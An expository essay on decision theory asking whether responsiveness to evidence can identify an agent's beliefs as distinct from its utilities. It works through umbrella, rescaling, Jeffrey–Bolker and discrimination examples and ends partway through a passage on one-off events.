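# Responsiveness to evidence as the mark of belief when an agent's goals also learn

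## The proposal that beliefs are what evidence changes

Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose, explains an action by what the agent believes about the world and how much it wants each possible outcome. A walker carries an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and dislikes getting wet. An observer who sees only the umbrella has to infer both the belief and the desire, and more than one pair would explain it. The walker may think rain is likely and mildly dislike getting wet, or think it is unlikely but strongly dislike getting wet.

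A natural way to tell the two apart is to see what changes when the walker learns something. A weather report should change what she expects but not how much she dislikes getting soaked. The general rule, called the evidence test, is that beliefs are the states that observation updates and utilities are the states it leaves fixed. This rule is easy to apply to the walker but much harder to apply to an agent whose goals also seem to respond to evidence.

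### Credence, utility and learning

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The walker's credence in rain this afternoon might be 0.1. A *utility function* assigns each fully specified outcome a number for how good it is for the agent, say 10 for staying dry with free hands, 8 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 for a soaking. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by credence. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so she leaves it.

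Then she hears a forecast of rain. The *likelihood* of an observation is its probability if a given hypothesis is true. Suppose the forecaster announces rain before 90% of the afternoons that turn out wet and before 10% of those that stay dry, which makes the likelihoods 0.9 and 0.1. *Conditionalization*, the Bayesian rule for learning, sets the new credence in X after learning E equal to the old credence in X given E. For the walker this comes to

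P(rain | forecast) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

Leaving the umbrella at home is now worth only 5, and she takes it. The utilities 10, 8 and 0 have not moved.

Conditionalization also implies the *martingale property*, which says that an agent's current estimate equals the probability-weighted average of the estimates she might hold later. Before the walker turns on the radio, she gives a probability of 0.18 to hearing a rain forecast, which would raise her credence to 0.5. With probability 0.82 she will hear no such forecast, and her credence will fall to about 0.012. The weighted average of the two is 0.1, her current credence, so she doesn't expect her credence to rise on average even though she is sure it will change.

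An agent's choices do not determine these numbers. Expected utility multiplies credence by utility, so an observer can attribute to the walker a higher credence in wet afternoons and proportionally lower stakes on them, and still predict the same choices. This requires allowing her utility for the same prize to differ with the weather. Each pairing of a probability function with a utility function that accounts for an agent's preferences is a *decomposition* of those preferences, and in general there are many.

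### What a contrary perception does

The evidence test has a precursor in philosophers' attempts to say what makes a mental state a belief or a desire. David Hume held that a desire, unlike a belief, is not a copy of anything. Later philosophers described the difference as one of "direction of fit", meaning that a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list and the purchases disagree, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective's record and the purchases disagree, the mistake is in the record.

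In 1994 Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a claim about cause and effect. He proposed that people tend to lose a belief that *p* when they have "a perception with the content that" *p* is false, while a desire for *p* usually survives such a perception and inclines them to make *p* true. Someone who believes the path is dry stops believing it on seeing it under water, but someone who wishes the path were dry goes on wishing it and may dig a drain. Sobel and Copp (2001) dispute Smith's proposal in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. They explain that he needs the phrase "a perception with the content that" because to perceive *that* the path is wet is already to believe it, which would make his account of belief circular. They also argue that the proposal misclassifies stubborn beliefs and fickle desires.

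Smith's formula is narrower than the evidence test because it covers only how a desire responds to evidence that it is unsatisfied. The walker still wants an umbrella after seeing an empty umbrella stand, as the formula predicts, but stops wanting one after hearing a reliable forecast of sun. Since evidence removes some desires, the test needs a way to exclude them.

### Ultimate and derived desires

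An *ultimate* desire is a desire for something for itself. A *derived* desire is a desire for something because of what one believes it leads to. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which calls ultimate desires "basic", gives wanting a hammer in order to hang a picture as an example of a derived desire, while wanting a headache to stop is usually basic. A weather forecast can change whether a walker wants an umbrella, but it doesn't affect whether she minds getting wet. In one of Schwarz's exercises, a person wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing that there will be free beer. The person's desire for the invitation has changed twice, though their feelings about Bob and beer may have stayed the same throughout.

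The evidence test concerns only ultimate desires. Schwarz isolates these formally by defining a *concern* as a proposition that settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. An agent who cares only about pain and admiration has four concerns, to which Schwarz assigns utilities of 5 (no pain, admired), 1 (pain, admired), 0 (no pain, not admired) and −5 (pain, not admired). These utilities make up the agent's intrinsic utility function, which is compatible with every credence function. Being in pain is not by itself a concern, and its utility depends on what the agent believes. If the agent's credence that pain would come with admiration is 0.5, being in pain has a utility of −2. If that credence rises to 0.9, the utility of being in pain rises to 0.4, while the four intrinsic utilities stay the same.

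It follows that derived desires change in a strict pattern when an agent learns. The utility of a proposition A is an average of intrinsic utilities, weighted by the agent's credences given A. After the agent conditionalizes on E, the weights are the old credences given A and E together. So long as the intrinsic utilities stay put,

U_new(A) = U_old(A and E).

Before the forecast, the walker assigned a value of 9 to leaving the umbrella, but only 5 to leaving it *on a day with a rain forecast*. After the forecast, she assigned 5 to leaving it. Her new value was the one she had already assigned conditional on the news she then received. Conditionalization with fixed ultimate desires cannot produce a change of wants that breaks this pattern.

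News can remove an ultimate desire without giving any reason to drop it. A sociable man who hears of a death may lose his taste for company, although he has learned nothing about company that he would earlier have counted against it. The evidence test can therefore work only if "updates" means changes because of what an observation supports, and doesn't cover every change that an observation causes.

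### From convention to principle

Decision theorists build the asymmetry into their models. In the standard model, as Schwarz summarizes it, an agent's credences change by conditionalization on sensory information, and the credences and intrinsic utilities together determine how much the agent wants everything else. The model has a rule for revising credences but none for revising intrinsic utilities. Keeping those utilities fixed is a default that the mathematics doesn't require. Schwarz leaves open whether to rule out some basic desires as irrational and whether to constrain how basic desires may change over time, and different answers give different models.

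The philosopher Brian Hedden stated the default as an explicit principle in order to argue against it. The chapter *Replacing Diachronic Principles* in his book *Reasons without Persons* (2015) presents "Utility Conditionalization" alongside ordinary conditionalization. (A diachronic principle governs how attitudes at one time should relate to attitudes at another.) Under the preference principle Hedden examines, as quoted in Lenman's review of the book, *Reasons without Humans* (2017), rationality requires that ultimate preferences do not change over time. Ultimate preferences are preferences between maximally specific possibilities, meaning complete ways the world might be.

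The same kind of argument supports both principles. A person who departs from conditionalization may accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. A person whose ultimate preferences shift may defeat his own purposes. In Lenman's variation on an example of Derek Parfit's, a Russian nobleman gives generously to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative ones in old age, so his gifts cancel out. Hedden rejects both arguments. He holds that rationality makes demands on a person only at a single moment, and that the rational "ought" does not apply to sequences of actions. On his view stability is convenient, as a good memory is, but rationality does not require it.

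The slogan "beliefs change, utilities don't" leaves out that conditionalization also keeps some attitudes fixed. It holds an agent to the conditional credences she had before the evidence arrived, which Hedden criticizes as unmotivated conservatism. An orthodox agent therefore has two sets of fixed attitudes. One governs how she would respond to each possible piece of evidence, and the other ranks complete outcomes. The only asymmetry is that evidence acts on the first set and never on the second.

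Lenman doubts that human beings have ultimate preferences in this sense, since whole possible worlds are too large and complex to think about one at a time. Schwarz's concerns are a weaker idealisation, because they need to specify only what the agent cares about. Even so, nobody can inspect a person's ranking of complete outcomes at two different times to see whether it changed. Whoever applies the test has to infer the ranking from choices, which are compatible with several decompositions.

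### Wei Dai's question and the conditioned dog

A 2009 discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, started from that difficulty. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai (2009) asked why human preferences should split into beliefs and values at all. Dai drew on an observation by another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, that two probability functions can replace a probability function and a utility function, and that one can mix the two until it is no longer clear which should be called "beliefs". Dai raised the possibility that the division is an accident of human evolution, without endorsing it. Dai thought the question mattered because people think of beliefs as right or wrong in a way that values are not. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed an AI that would work out what an ideal humanity would prefer, partly by replacing wrong beliefs with right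 ones, while treating values with far more respect, so classifying something as a belief would open it to correction.

Some of the replies amount to arguments for the evidence test. One was that an agent with a probability function and a utility function has to do only half the Bayesian updating that an agent with two probability functions would. Another was that natural selection favors organisms that pursue their biological goals without revising them, because they tend to leave more descendants. Both are reasons why a mind might keep stable goals separate from changing information, but neither shows that actual minds do.

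The sharpest exchange was about a dog that is prodded with a poker whenever it barks, and so barks less. One participant remarked that such conditioning blurs beliefs and values, since either a fall in the utility of barking or a new belief about what barking leads to would explain the change. The reply was that the blur comes from misclassification, because the dog values freedom from pain and its association between barking and the poker is a belief. On this view, any way of separating values from beliefs that yields frequently updated values is mistaken. Another participant objected that a neural network contains only activation weights, and that nothing in them distinguishes "barking brings a prod, which is bad" from "barking is less good than it was".

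Whether this dog expects a prod or has simply stopped liking to bark is a fact about the dog, and counting its barks does not establish which is true. The reply about bookkeeping attributes the whole change to what the dog expects. This is attractive because dogs dislike pain before any training, which makes that dislike a good candidate for the fixed value. But if the reply is applied generally, so that every revised value must turn out to have been a belief about some deeper value, no observation could count against the test.

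### Three readings of the test

Smith, Hedden and the contributors to LessWrong made more than one kind of claim. On the *descriptive* reading of the test, beliefs tend to change with evidence and ultimate desires tend not to. Smith's formula is descriptive, and a few exceptions do little to weaken it because it is about tendencies.

The *normative* reading is that only beliefs ought to change with evidence. Sobel and Copp read Anscombe's shopping list this way, since the example concerns where the mistake lies. A dogmatist who ignores every contrary fact is an exception to the descriptive claim but not to the normative one, because people fault him for it. The weaker version of this reading is Hume's view as Schwarz presents it, on which a person can coherently keep an ultimate goal whatever facts they discover. People may still change their goals, as long as they don't claim that the facts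 required it. Utility conditionalization is stricter and forbids the change.

On the *identifying* reading, the test is a method for an observer who does not yet know which states are the beliefs. The observer considers the decompositions that fit the agent's choices before and after some information arrives, and chooses the one on which only the probabilities change. The reply about the dog relies on this reading. Used this way, the test succeeds only if exactly one decomposition passes. If several pass, the beliefs remain unidentified, and if none pass, the observer has to conclude that the agent's goals changed or that the agent did not conditionalize.

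Two kinds of agent are hard cases for this proposal. One is a machine that learns its reward. A household robot is built to serve its owner's preferences but does not know what they are. It makes coffee, sees the owner pour it away, and makes tea from then on. Its designer can say that the robot's goal has always been to give the owner what the owner wants, and that only its credence about what that is has changed. A visitor who has seen only the drinks could just as well say that the robot used to value making coffee and now values making tea.

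The other is a person whose values shift, such as the Russian nobleman discussed earlier. In old age he may still want what he wanted at twenty, a country whose people live well, but have come to think that conservatives are more likely to achieve this. Or he may have learned no such thing, and now care about order and tradition for their own sake. His record of donations fits either explanation.

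## Why updating alone does not single out the beliefs

More than one decomposition can pass the evidence test, even in the simple case of the umbrella.

Ann and Beth are each deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Ann thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. Taking the umbrella is worth 4 to her if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. Beth's credence in rain is 0.75, her utilities for rain are a third of Ann's, and her utilities for dry weather are the same.

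Both of them take the umbrella. They then hear a forecaster announce a dry afternoon. The forecaster makes this announcement before 10% of wet afternoons and 90% of dry ones, and both women know this. Conditionalization gives

Ann: P(rain | "dry") = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

Beth: P(rain | "dry") = (0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.25.

Both now leave the umbrella at home.

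| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of taking it (rain, dry) | 4, 1 | 4/3, 1 |
| Utility of leaving it (rain, dry) | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Credence in rain, before and after | 0.5, then 0.1 | 0.75, then 0.25 |
| Expected utility before (take, leave) | 2.5, 1 | 1.25, 0.5 |
| Expected utility after (take, leave) | 1.3, 1.8 | about 1.08, 1.5 |

An observer who sees a walker pick up her umbrella, hear the forecast and put the umbrella back cannot tell whether she is Ann or Beth. Both conditionalize with the same likelihoods, keep their utilities fixed and satisfy the martingale property. Ann assigns a dry forecast a probability of 0.5 and Beth assigns it 0.3, but their decisions about the umbrella don't show this difference.

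Ann's odds of rain against dry weather go from 1:1 to 1:9, and Beth's go from 3:1 to 1:3. Both divide their odds by nine because the forecast is nine times as likely before a dry afternoon as before a wet one. A person's response to the forecast can therefore show how much her odds changed, but not what they were before.

### Why no forecast tells them apart

Beth is one of infinitely many rivals to Ann. Let P(s) be the credence in a state of the world s, and U(a, s) the utility of doing act a in that state. Choose any positive number g(s) for each state and define

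P'(s) = g(s)P(s) / G and U'(a, s) = U(a, s) / g(s),

where G is the sum of g(s)P(s) over all states, which makes the new credences add up to 1. Setting g to 3 for rain and 1 for dry weather turns Ann into Beth. When credence multiplies utility, g(s) cancels, so each act's expected utility is its old value divided by G. For Beth, G is 2, and all of her expected utilities before the forecast are half of Ann's.

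Now suppose a signal arrives with likelihood L(s) in state s. Let M be the sum of P(s)L(s), and N the sum of g(s)P(s)L(s). After conditionalizing, the original credence in s is P(s)L(s)/M and the rival credence is g(s)P(s)L(s)/N. The rival's expected utility for act a is then

Σ [g(s)P(s)L(s)/N] × [U(a, s)/g(s)] = (1/N) Σ P(s)L(s)U(a, s) = (M/N) × (the original expected utility of a).

Since M/N is positive and the same for every act, the two agents rank the acts in the same order. For the dry forecast M is 0.5 and N is 0.6, so Beth's expected utilities are five-sixths of Ann's. The result holds for any likelihoods. The new credences also differ by the same factors g(s) as the old ones, so the result still holds after any number of further forecasts.

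An example in *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* seems to contradict this, but it follows the value of only one option, and a decision depends on how options compare. In the example, a founder gives her start-up a 90% chance of success when the true figure is 10%. Evidence that is twice as likely if the start-up will succeed should raise 10% to about 18%, but it raises 90% only to about 95%. For her expected utility to grow as much as it should, her credence would have to reach 164%. Now suppose success is worth 100, failure 0, and a job she could take instead 15 either way. A founder with the accurate credence of 10% values the start-up at 10 and prefers the job. After the evidence, she values the start-up at 18 and prefers it. To make the same initial choices, a founder with a credence of 90% must have a ninth of these utilities where the start-up would succeed and nine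 times these utilities where it would fail. After the evidence, her value for the start-up rises only from 10 to about 10.5, but her value for the job falls from 15 to about 8.7, so she switches too.

Betting does not distinguish Ann from Beth either. Suppose a friend offers each of them a coin and lets her choose whether to receive it if it rains or if it stays dry. Ann values the coin at 1 in any weather and is indifferent between the two bets. Beth values it at 1/3 in rain and 1 in dry weather, so both bets are worth 0.25 to her and she is indifferent too. Beth has a *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the same prize is worth different amounts to her in different states of the world.

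Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability is the standard one in economics, excluded agents like Beth by assuming that a prize has the same utility in every state. But *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's axioms about preference do not imply this assumption. By the rescaling argument above, infinitely many prior probability functions fit the same preferences. Even if a person's beliefs take the form of a probability function, we cannot tell from her choices whether Savage's method has found it. Someone who prefers Ann's decomposition to Beth's is therefore assuming something about the value of coins in the rain, and the forecast does not support that assumption.

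Finance has a practical counterpart to Beth. Traders price options and similar contracts with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which give extra weight to states in which an additional dollar is worth more, such as a market crash. A commenter on an online post by Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, observes that these numbers feel like probabilities to the people who use them every day. They follow the same mathematical rules as other probabilities, but the number assigned to a crash depends on both how likely a crash is and how much people would need money in one.

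### Mixing credence and utility in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Savage's assumption requires a distinction between states of the world and the prizes an agent receives in them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a decision theory without that distinction, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates the difference with one of Savage's prizes, a refreshing swim with friends. The value of the swim depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and the value of getting cramp depends on how likely she is to drown if she does. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent therefore has both a credence and a utility for every proposition.

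Preferences do not settle the credences in this theory either. As Broome sets out Bolker's uniqueness theorem, two pairs (P, U) and (P', U') represent the same preferences if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that, for every proposition A,

P'(A) = P(A)(cU(A) + d) and U'(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d).

The numbers must meet three conditions. The quantity ad − bc must be positive, so that U' rises whenever U does. For every A, cU(A) + d must be positive, so that no credence becomes zero or negative. And cU(T) + d must equal 1, where T is the proposition true in every possible world, so that the credences still add up to 1. If c is 0, then d is 1, the credences stay the same, and only the zero point and unit of the utilities change, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. If c is not 0, the new credence in a proposition depends partly on how good its truth would be.

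To apply this to the umbrella, we need credences for the walker's own acts as well as for the weather. Suppose Ann thinks she is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it, whatever the weather. Each of the four combinations of act and weather then has a credence of 0.25, and their average utility is 1.75. Let Cleo be the agent we get by setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.4 and d = 0.3. Her credence and utility are 0.475 and about 2.11 for taking the umbrella in rain, 0.175 and about 1.43 for taking it in dry weather, 0.075 and 0 for leaving it in rain, and 0.275 and about 1.82 for leaving it in dry weather.

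Before the forecast, Cleo values taking the umbrella at about 1.92 and leaving it at about 1.43. After a dry forecast with the usual likelihoods, she values taking it at about 1.59 and leaving it at about 1.76. Like Ann, she switches to leaving the umbrella, and her utilities for the four combinations stay the same.

Cleo's beliefs are peculiar, though, and many decision theorists would object to them. Her credence in rain is 0.73 supposing she takes the umbrella and 0.21 supposing she leaves it, as if the umbrella were a sign of the weather. In causal decision theory, of which Savage's theory is the leading example, the probabilities of states do not depend on what the agent does. That requirement excludes Cleo but not Beth, whose credence in rain is 0.75 whether or not she takes her umbrella. To exclude both women, an observer needs the causal requirement and Savage's assumption about prizes,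 neither of which is a claim about how beliefs respond to evidence.

The Jeffrey–Bolker theory does fix the credences in one case, when an agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any c other than 0 would then make cU(A) + d negative for some proposition A, so c has to be 0. Ann's utilities run from 0 to 4, so c can be anything between about −0.44 and 0.57.

### Learning before or after the change of description

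Cleo's agreement with Ann after the forecast is no accident of the numbers. When an agent with the pair (P, U) learns E, her new credence and utility for a proposition A are

P_E(A) = P(A and E) / P(E) and U_E(A) = U(A and E).

The second equation is the pattern that derived desires follow when ultimate desires stay fixed. Suppose an observer first transforms (P, U) into (P', U') and then conditionalizes on E. Writing k for cU(E) + d, the result is

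P'_E(A) = P(A and E)(cU(A and E) + d) / [P(E)(cU(E) + d)] = P_E(A)(cU_E(A) + d) / k

U'_E(A) = U'(A and E) = (aU_E(A) + b) / (cU_E(A) + d).

Suppose the observer conditionalizes first and then transforms (P_E, U_E) with the same four numbers. The utilities are the same as above. The credences are P_E(A)(cU_E(A) + d), which add up to k instead of 1, and dividing them by k gives the credences above. This is equivalent to transforming the updated pair with a/k, b/k, c/k and d/k, which meet all three of Bolker's conditions for that pair. The order of the two steps therefore makes no difference, and the updated pairs represent the same preferences.

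The utilities of complete worlds also stay fixed under both descriptions. If w is a world in which E is true, then "w and E" is w, so U_E(w) = U(w) and U'_E(w) = U'(w). Bolker's axioms rule out single worlds, because they require that every proposition can be divided further. But the same reasoning applies to any proposition that entails E, so nothing the agent cares about changes value under either description.

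Abram Demski's *probability is real and value is complex* illustrates this with a picture that combines ideas from Vladimir Nesov and Scott Garrabrant. In *Bayesian utility* (2009), Nesov multiplied each event's probability P by its expected utility to get a second quantity, Q. This is the second probability function in the observation that Wei Dai took up. When A and B cannot both happen, the Q of "A or B" is the Q of A plus the Q of B, and an agent can update Q on evidence by the same rule as P. Garrabrant then suggested treating each event's P and Q as the coordinates of an arrow.

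Each event can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, with P on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical. The arrow's slope, Q/P, is the event's expected utility, so the agent prefers arrows with higher slopes. Joining the arrows for two incompatible events A and B end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". Rotating or stretching the whole diagram, without flipping it over, keeps the arrows in the same order of preference but changes their horizontal lengths, and so the credences. Conditionalizing on E erases the arrows of all the worlds where E is false and lengthens the others by a common factor. Rotating the diagram before erasing those arrows gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. The remaining arrows keep their slopes, so the utilities of those worlds stay the same.

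The rotation is limited because credences cannot be negative and every arrow must still point to the right, but it can be surprisingly large. If we add 1 to each of Ann's utilities, so that they are all positive, and make the new credence in each combination proportional to its increased utility, we get an agent with a credence of 5/11 in having her umbrella in the rain and only 1/11 in being caught without it. This agent's utility for each combination is negative and proportional to −1 divided by the utility it replaces. She seems far too optimistic, yet she conditionalizes perfectly and makes the same decisions as Ann.

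Demski admits to having no good intuitive explanation of how a rotated agent thinks, but thinks the oddity really does follow from the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms and calls it "cheating" to choose other axioms that rule it out. The post suggests that a probability might express how much an agent cares about what happens in a given world, rather than how likely she thinks that world is. The mathematics does not require this interpretation. Commenters replied that someone who starts with only a preference ordering should not expect to recover probabilities from it, and that the physicist E. T. Jaynes had defined probabilities through the coherence of beliefs before introducing utilities. These replies are a good defence of the distinction between belief and desire, but they do not show how an observer could tell the two apart from an agent's choices.

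Ann, Beth and Cleo all pass the evidence test, so it cannot identify which woman's credences are the walker's beliefs. This counts against the identifying reading of the test. It does not count against the descriptive and normative readings, because all three women change their credences in response to evidence, as those readings say people do or should, and none changes her ultimate desires.

### Updating the utilities instead

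The normative reading faces a different problem. Vassend (2021), in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, points out that the formal theory allows an agent to hold her probabilities fixed and update her utilities. He holds that there are good arguments for updating utilities too, and concludes that nothing justifies updating beliefs but not desires in light of evidence. Decision theorists already have models in which desires change. Richard Bradley compares three models of preference change in *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change*. Two keep fundamental desires fixed, and the third, which he calls generalized conditioning, lets them change.

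The umbrella example shows how updating the utilities could work. Dora starts with Ann's credences and Ann's utilities. When she hears the dry forecast, she keeps her credence in rain at 0.5 and multiplies her utilities by the likelihoods, 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for dry weather. Taking the umbrella is now worth 0.4 to her in rain and 0.9 in dry weather, and leaving it is worth 0 and 1.8. Her expected utilities are 0.65 for taking it and 0.9 for leaving it, half of Ann's 1.3 and 1.8, so she leaves it at home.

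In general, Dora's expected utility for an act is Σ P(s)L(s)U(a, s), which is M times Ann's, where M is the prior probability of the signal. As long as M doesn't depend on which act the agent chooses, Dora and Ann will make the same decisions after every signal. But an agent who updates both her utilities and her credences counts the evidence twice. Suppose a walker values having an umbrella in the rain at 20 and otherwise shares Ann's utilities. After one dry forecast she should still take the umbrella, since the expected utility is 2.9 for taking it and 1.8 for leaving it. If she conditionalizes and also multiplies her utilities by the likelihoods, she gets 1.01 for taking it and 1.62 for leaving it, so she leaves it at home, as though two independent forecasters had predicted dry weather.

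Someone who wants to show that Dora is doing something wrong might look to the arguments for conditionalization. One of them, due to Brown, evaluates an updating rule by its practical results. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains that the rule's utility in a given world is the utility of the act the agent would choose there after following it. By this standard, Dora does as well as Ann if both are judged by the utilities they started with, because they choose the same acts.

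An argument from accuracy does better. In *Justifying conditionalization*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) defend the rule because it maximizes expected *epistemic* utility, which measures how well a set of credences represents the truth. One such measure is the squared difference between a credence in rain and the truth, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. Before any forecast, Ann expects an average squared error of 0.09 if she conditionalizes and 0.25 if she keeps her credence at 0.5, as Dora does. This gives Ann a reason to change her credences when evidence arrives, but no reason to keep her utilities fixed. In this case, the danger of counting evidence twice gives her a separate reason to keep them fixed. The accuracy argument also doesn't count against Beth, who expects an error of about 0.08 if she conditionalizes and 0.19 if she doesn't.

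The comparison of errors assumes that Dora's 0.5 is her credence in rain, and the best reply to the example denies this. After the forecast, Dora values every outcome in rain at a tenth of its former value, whether or not she has her umbrella, and every outcome in dry weather at nine-tenths. A factor that applies equally to all the outcomes in a state, and that changes in proportion to the likelihood of the evidence, functions as a credence. Multiplying Dora's 0.5 for each state by these factors gives 0.05 and 0.45, and scaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.1 and 0.9, which are Ann's credences after the forecast. On this view, the change in Dora's utilities is really a change in her beliefs.

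This reply does not explain away every change in utility. If Dora stopped minding the weight of an umbrella, the value of taking it in dry weather might rise from 1 to 2 while the value of leaving it stayed at 2. Multiplying both values by a common factor could not produce that change, so it would have to be a change in what she wants. Evidence other than her choices can also distinguish Dora's supposed loss of concern about rain from an ordinary change of expectation. If she is caught in a shower and finds a soaking as unpleasant as ever, her concern about rain did not fall to a tenth of what it was. Her decisions during the shower would not show this, because dividing all her utilities for rain by ten leaves their order unchanged.

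The reply therefore defends the normative reading against this way of updating utilities. It doesn't help the identifying reading, because it recovers only the factors that the forecast added to Dora's utilities. We cannot tell from those factors whether the 4 she first assigned to having an umbrella in the rain measured only desire or, as Beth's decomposition implies, part of it was credence in rain.

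## What choices before and after information can reveal

Given the same forecast, Ann and Beth respond in the same way, but Ann expects a dry forecast half the time and Beth only 30% of the time. A long record of afternoons can reveal this difference if each forecast comes as often as the walker expects.

Suppose an observer watches the walker on a hundred similar afternoons. The walker always picks up her umbrella, turns on the radio, and puts the umbrella back if the forecast is dry. She is Ann if she puts it back on about 50 afternoons, and Beth if she puts it back on about 30. The observer can tell which forecast she heard from her choices, without hearing the radio.

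### Counting the forecasts

The observer can work out the walker's credences from some bets without knowing how reliable the forecaster is. Before the forecast, the walker will swap a coin paid if it rains for a coin paid if it stays dry, one for one. After a dry forecast, she wants nine coins paid if it rains for each coin paid if it stays dry that she gives up. After a rain forecast, the rate is reversed. Ann and Beth both trade at these rates.

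If a coin is worth the same to the walker in any weather, the rates equal her odds of rain, which are 1:1 before the forecast, 1:9 after a dry forecast and 9:1 after a rain forecast. If a coin is worth g times as much to her in dry weather as in rain, the observer has to multiply each rate by g to get her odds. For Ann g is 1, and for Beth it is 3.

The martingale property settles which g is right. It makes the walker's credence before the forecast a weighted average of her credences afterwards, and if her expectations are accurate, the weights are the observed frequencies of the forecasts. Writing f for the share of afternoons with a dry forecast, this requires

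g/(1 + g) = f × g/(9 + g) + (1 − f) × 9g/(1 + 9g),

and the only non-zero solution is g = (9 − 10f)/(10f − 1). When f is 0.5, g is 1 and the walker is Ann. When f is 0.3, g is 3 and she is Beth. Out of infinitely many decompositions that fit her decisions, the frequency of the forecasts leaves one.

The economist Jay Lu (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Bayesian Identification*. The observer sees how often an agent chooses each option from a set, but not the private signals behind the choices. Lu shows that choices under two "informational treatments", one strictly more informative than the other, identify both the agent's beliefs and her state-dependent utilities. If the observer already knows the likelihoods of the signals, one treatment is enough. The UCI School of Social Sciences' announcement of a talk on an early version, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*,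 describes data even closer to the umbrella example. There, the agent's preferences before a signal and her choices after it identify her prior credences, the likelihoods of the signals and her utilities. The walker before the forecast is in effect in a treatment with no information.

A second treatment helps the observer detect a wrong g. With only the choices made after the forecast, the observer could pick any g and take the walker's average credence as her prior. Once there are two treatments, both averages must equal the same prior, and a wrong g makes them differ. If the observer assumes Ann has Beth's g of 3, Ann's inferred credence in rain is 0.75 before the forecast but averages about 0.61 after it.

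Lu assumes that the agent is Bayesian and that signals affect her beliefs but not her tastes. The assumption about tastes is the evidence test itself, so the theorem gives the test no independent support. It does answer the objection to the identifying reading that too many decompositions pass the test, because only one passes given accurate expectations and enough data. An observer who rejected the assumption about tastes could still describe Ann as someone like Dora, who keeps her credences and changes her utilities, and no tally of forecasts would refute that description.

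The observer can sometimes tell from the data that an assumption has failed. If dry forecasts came on 95% of afternoons, the formula would give a negative g, and no decomposition would fit. But any frequency between 10% and 90% yields a positive g, even if the walker's expectations are wrong. If she is Beth, and dry forecasts come half the time instead of the 30% she expects, the observer will conclude that she is Ann, mistaking her pessimism about the weather for a greater concern about what happens in the rain.

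### Prejudice or low expectations

That error matters a lot in one of the main applications of Lu's theorem. Economists call discrimination *taste-based* when it comes from dislike of a group, and *statistical* when it comes from beliefs about its members. A manager who rejects minority applicants may be doing either. UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data*, a summary of Lu's research, suggests looking at what happens when employers introduce a job test, since information about applicants should affect the manager's beliefs but not any prejudice.

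Suppose a qualified hire is worth 1 to a manager, an unqualified hire −1, and a rejection 0. Ed doesn't dislike the minority group but believes that only 40% of its applicants are qualified. Hiring one is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to him on average, so he rejects them all. Fay believes that 60% are qualified, but she dislikes working with members of the group, which lowers the value of hiring one by 0.4. Hiring one is worth 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.2 to her on average, so she also rejects them all.

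Now a test reveals exactly who is qualified. Ed hires everyone who passes, and so does Fay, because a qualified hire is still worth 0.6 to her. If both had accurate beliefs about their applicants, Ed now hires 40% of his and Fay hires 60% of hers. Fay's larger increase is the sign of prejudice, because an unprejudiced manager with her applicants would have hired them before the test.

UCLA Economics proposes the same comparison for loan approvals before and after automated credit scoring, and for medical advice before and after better diagnostic technology. In the medical case, the "taste" is a doctor's hidden financial interest in a drug.

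The inference fails for a third manager, Gil. He doesn't dislike the group and, like Ed, believes that 40% of its applicants are qualified, but in his case the true figure is 60%. He rejects them all before the test and hires 60% of them after it, as Fay does. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2020), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, show in theory and by experiment that researchers who don't allow for mistaken beliefs of this kind will misclassify the resulting discrimination as taste-based. The inference therefore depends on the assumption that expectations are accurate, and when they aren't, a false belief like Gil's looks like a desire.

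Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, lets the observer see which state of the world occurred as well as what the agent chose, and uses this to derive a test of whether the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities given her private information. In one example, an employer at a job fair may have biased beliefs about a group, a preference for another group, or both. Either one alone makes the employer hire the favoured group more often, and the two together can widen the gap. The gap is not enough to distinguish bias from preference, and Duraj's general results need choices from many different sets of options. They also assume that a prize is worth the same in every state. Lu avoids that assumption, so the value of a coin can depend on the weather, but takes the walker's expectations as correct instead of testing them.

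### Betting on something with no stakes

Counting signals doesn't work for an event that happens only once. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) discusses a woman whose husband has been paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness. Nobody knows whether he will recover within the year, and she would value extra money more if he did.

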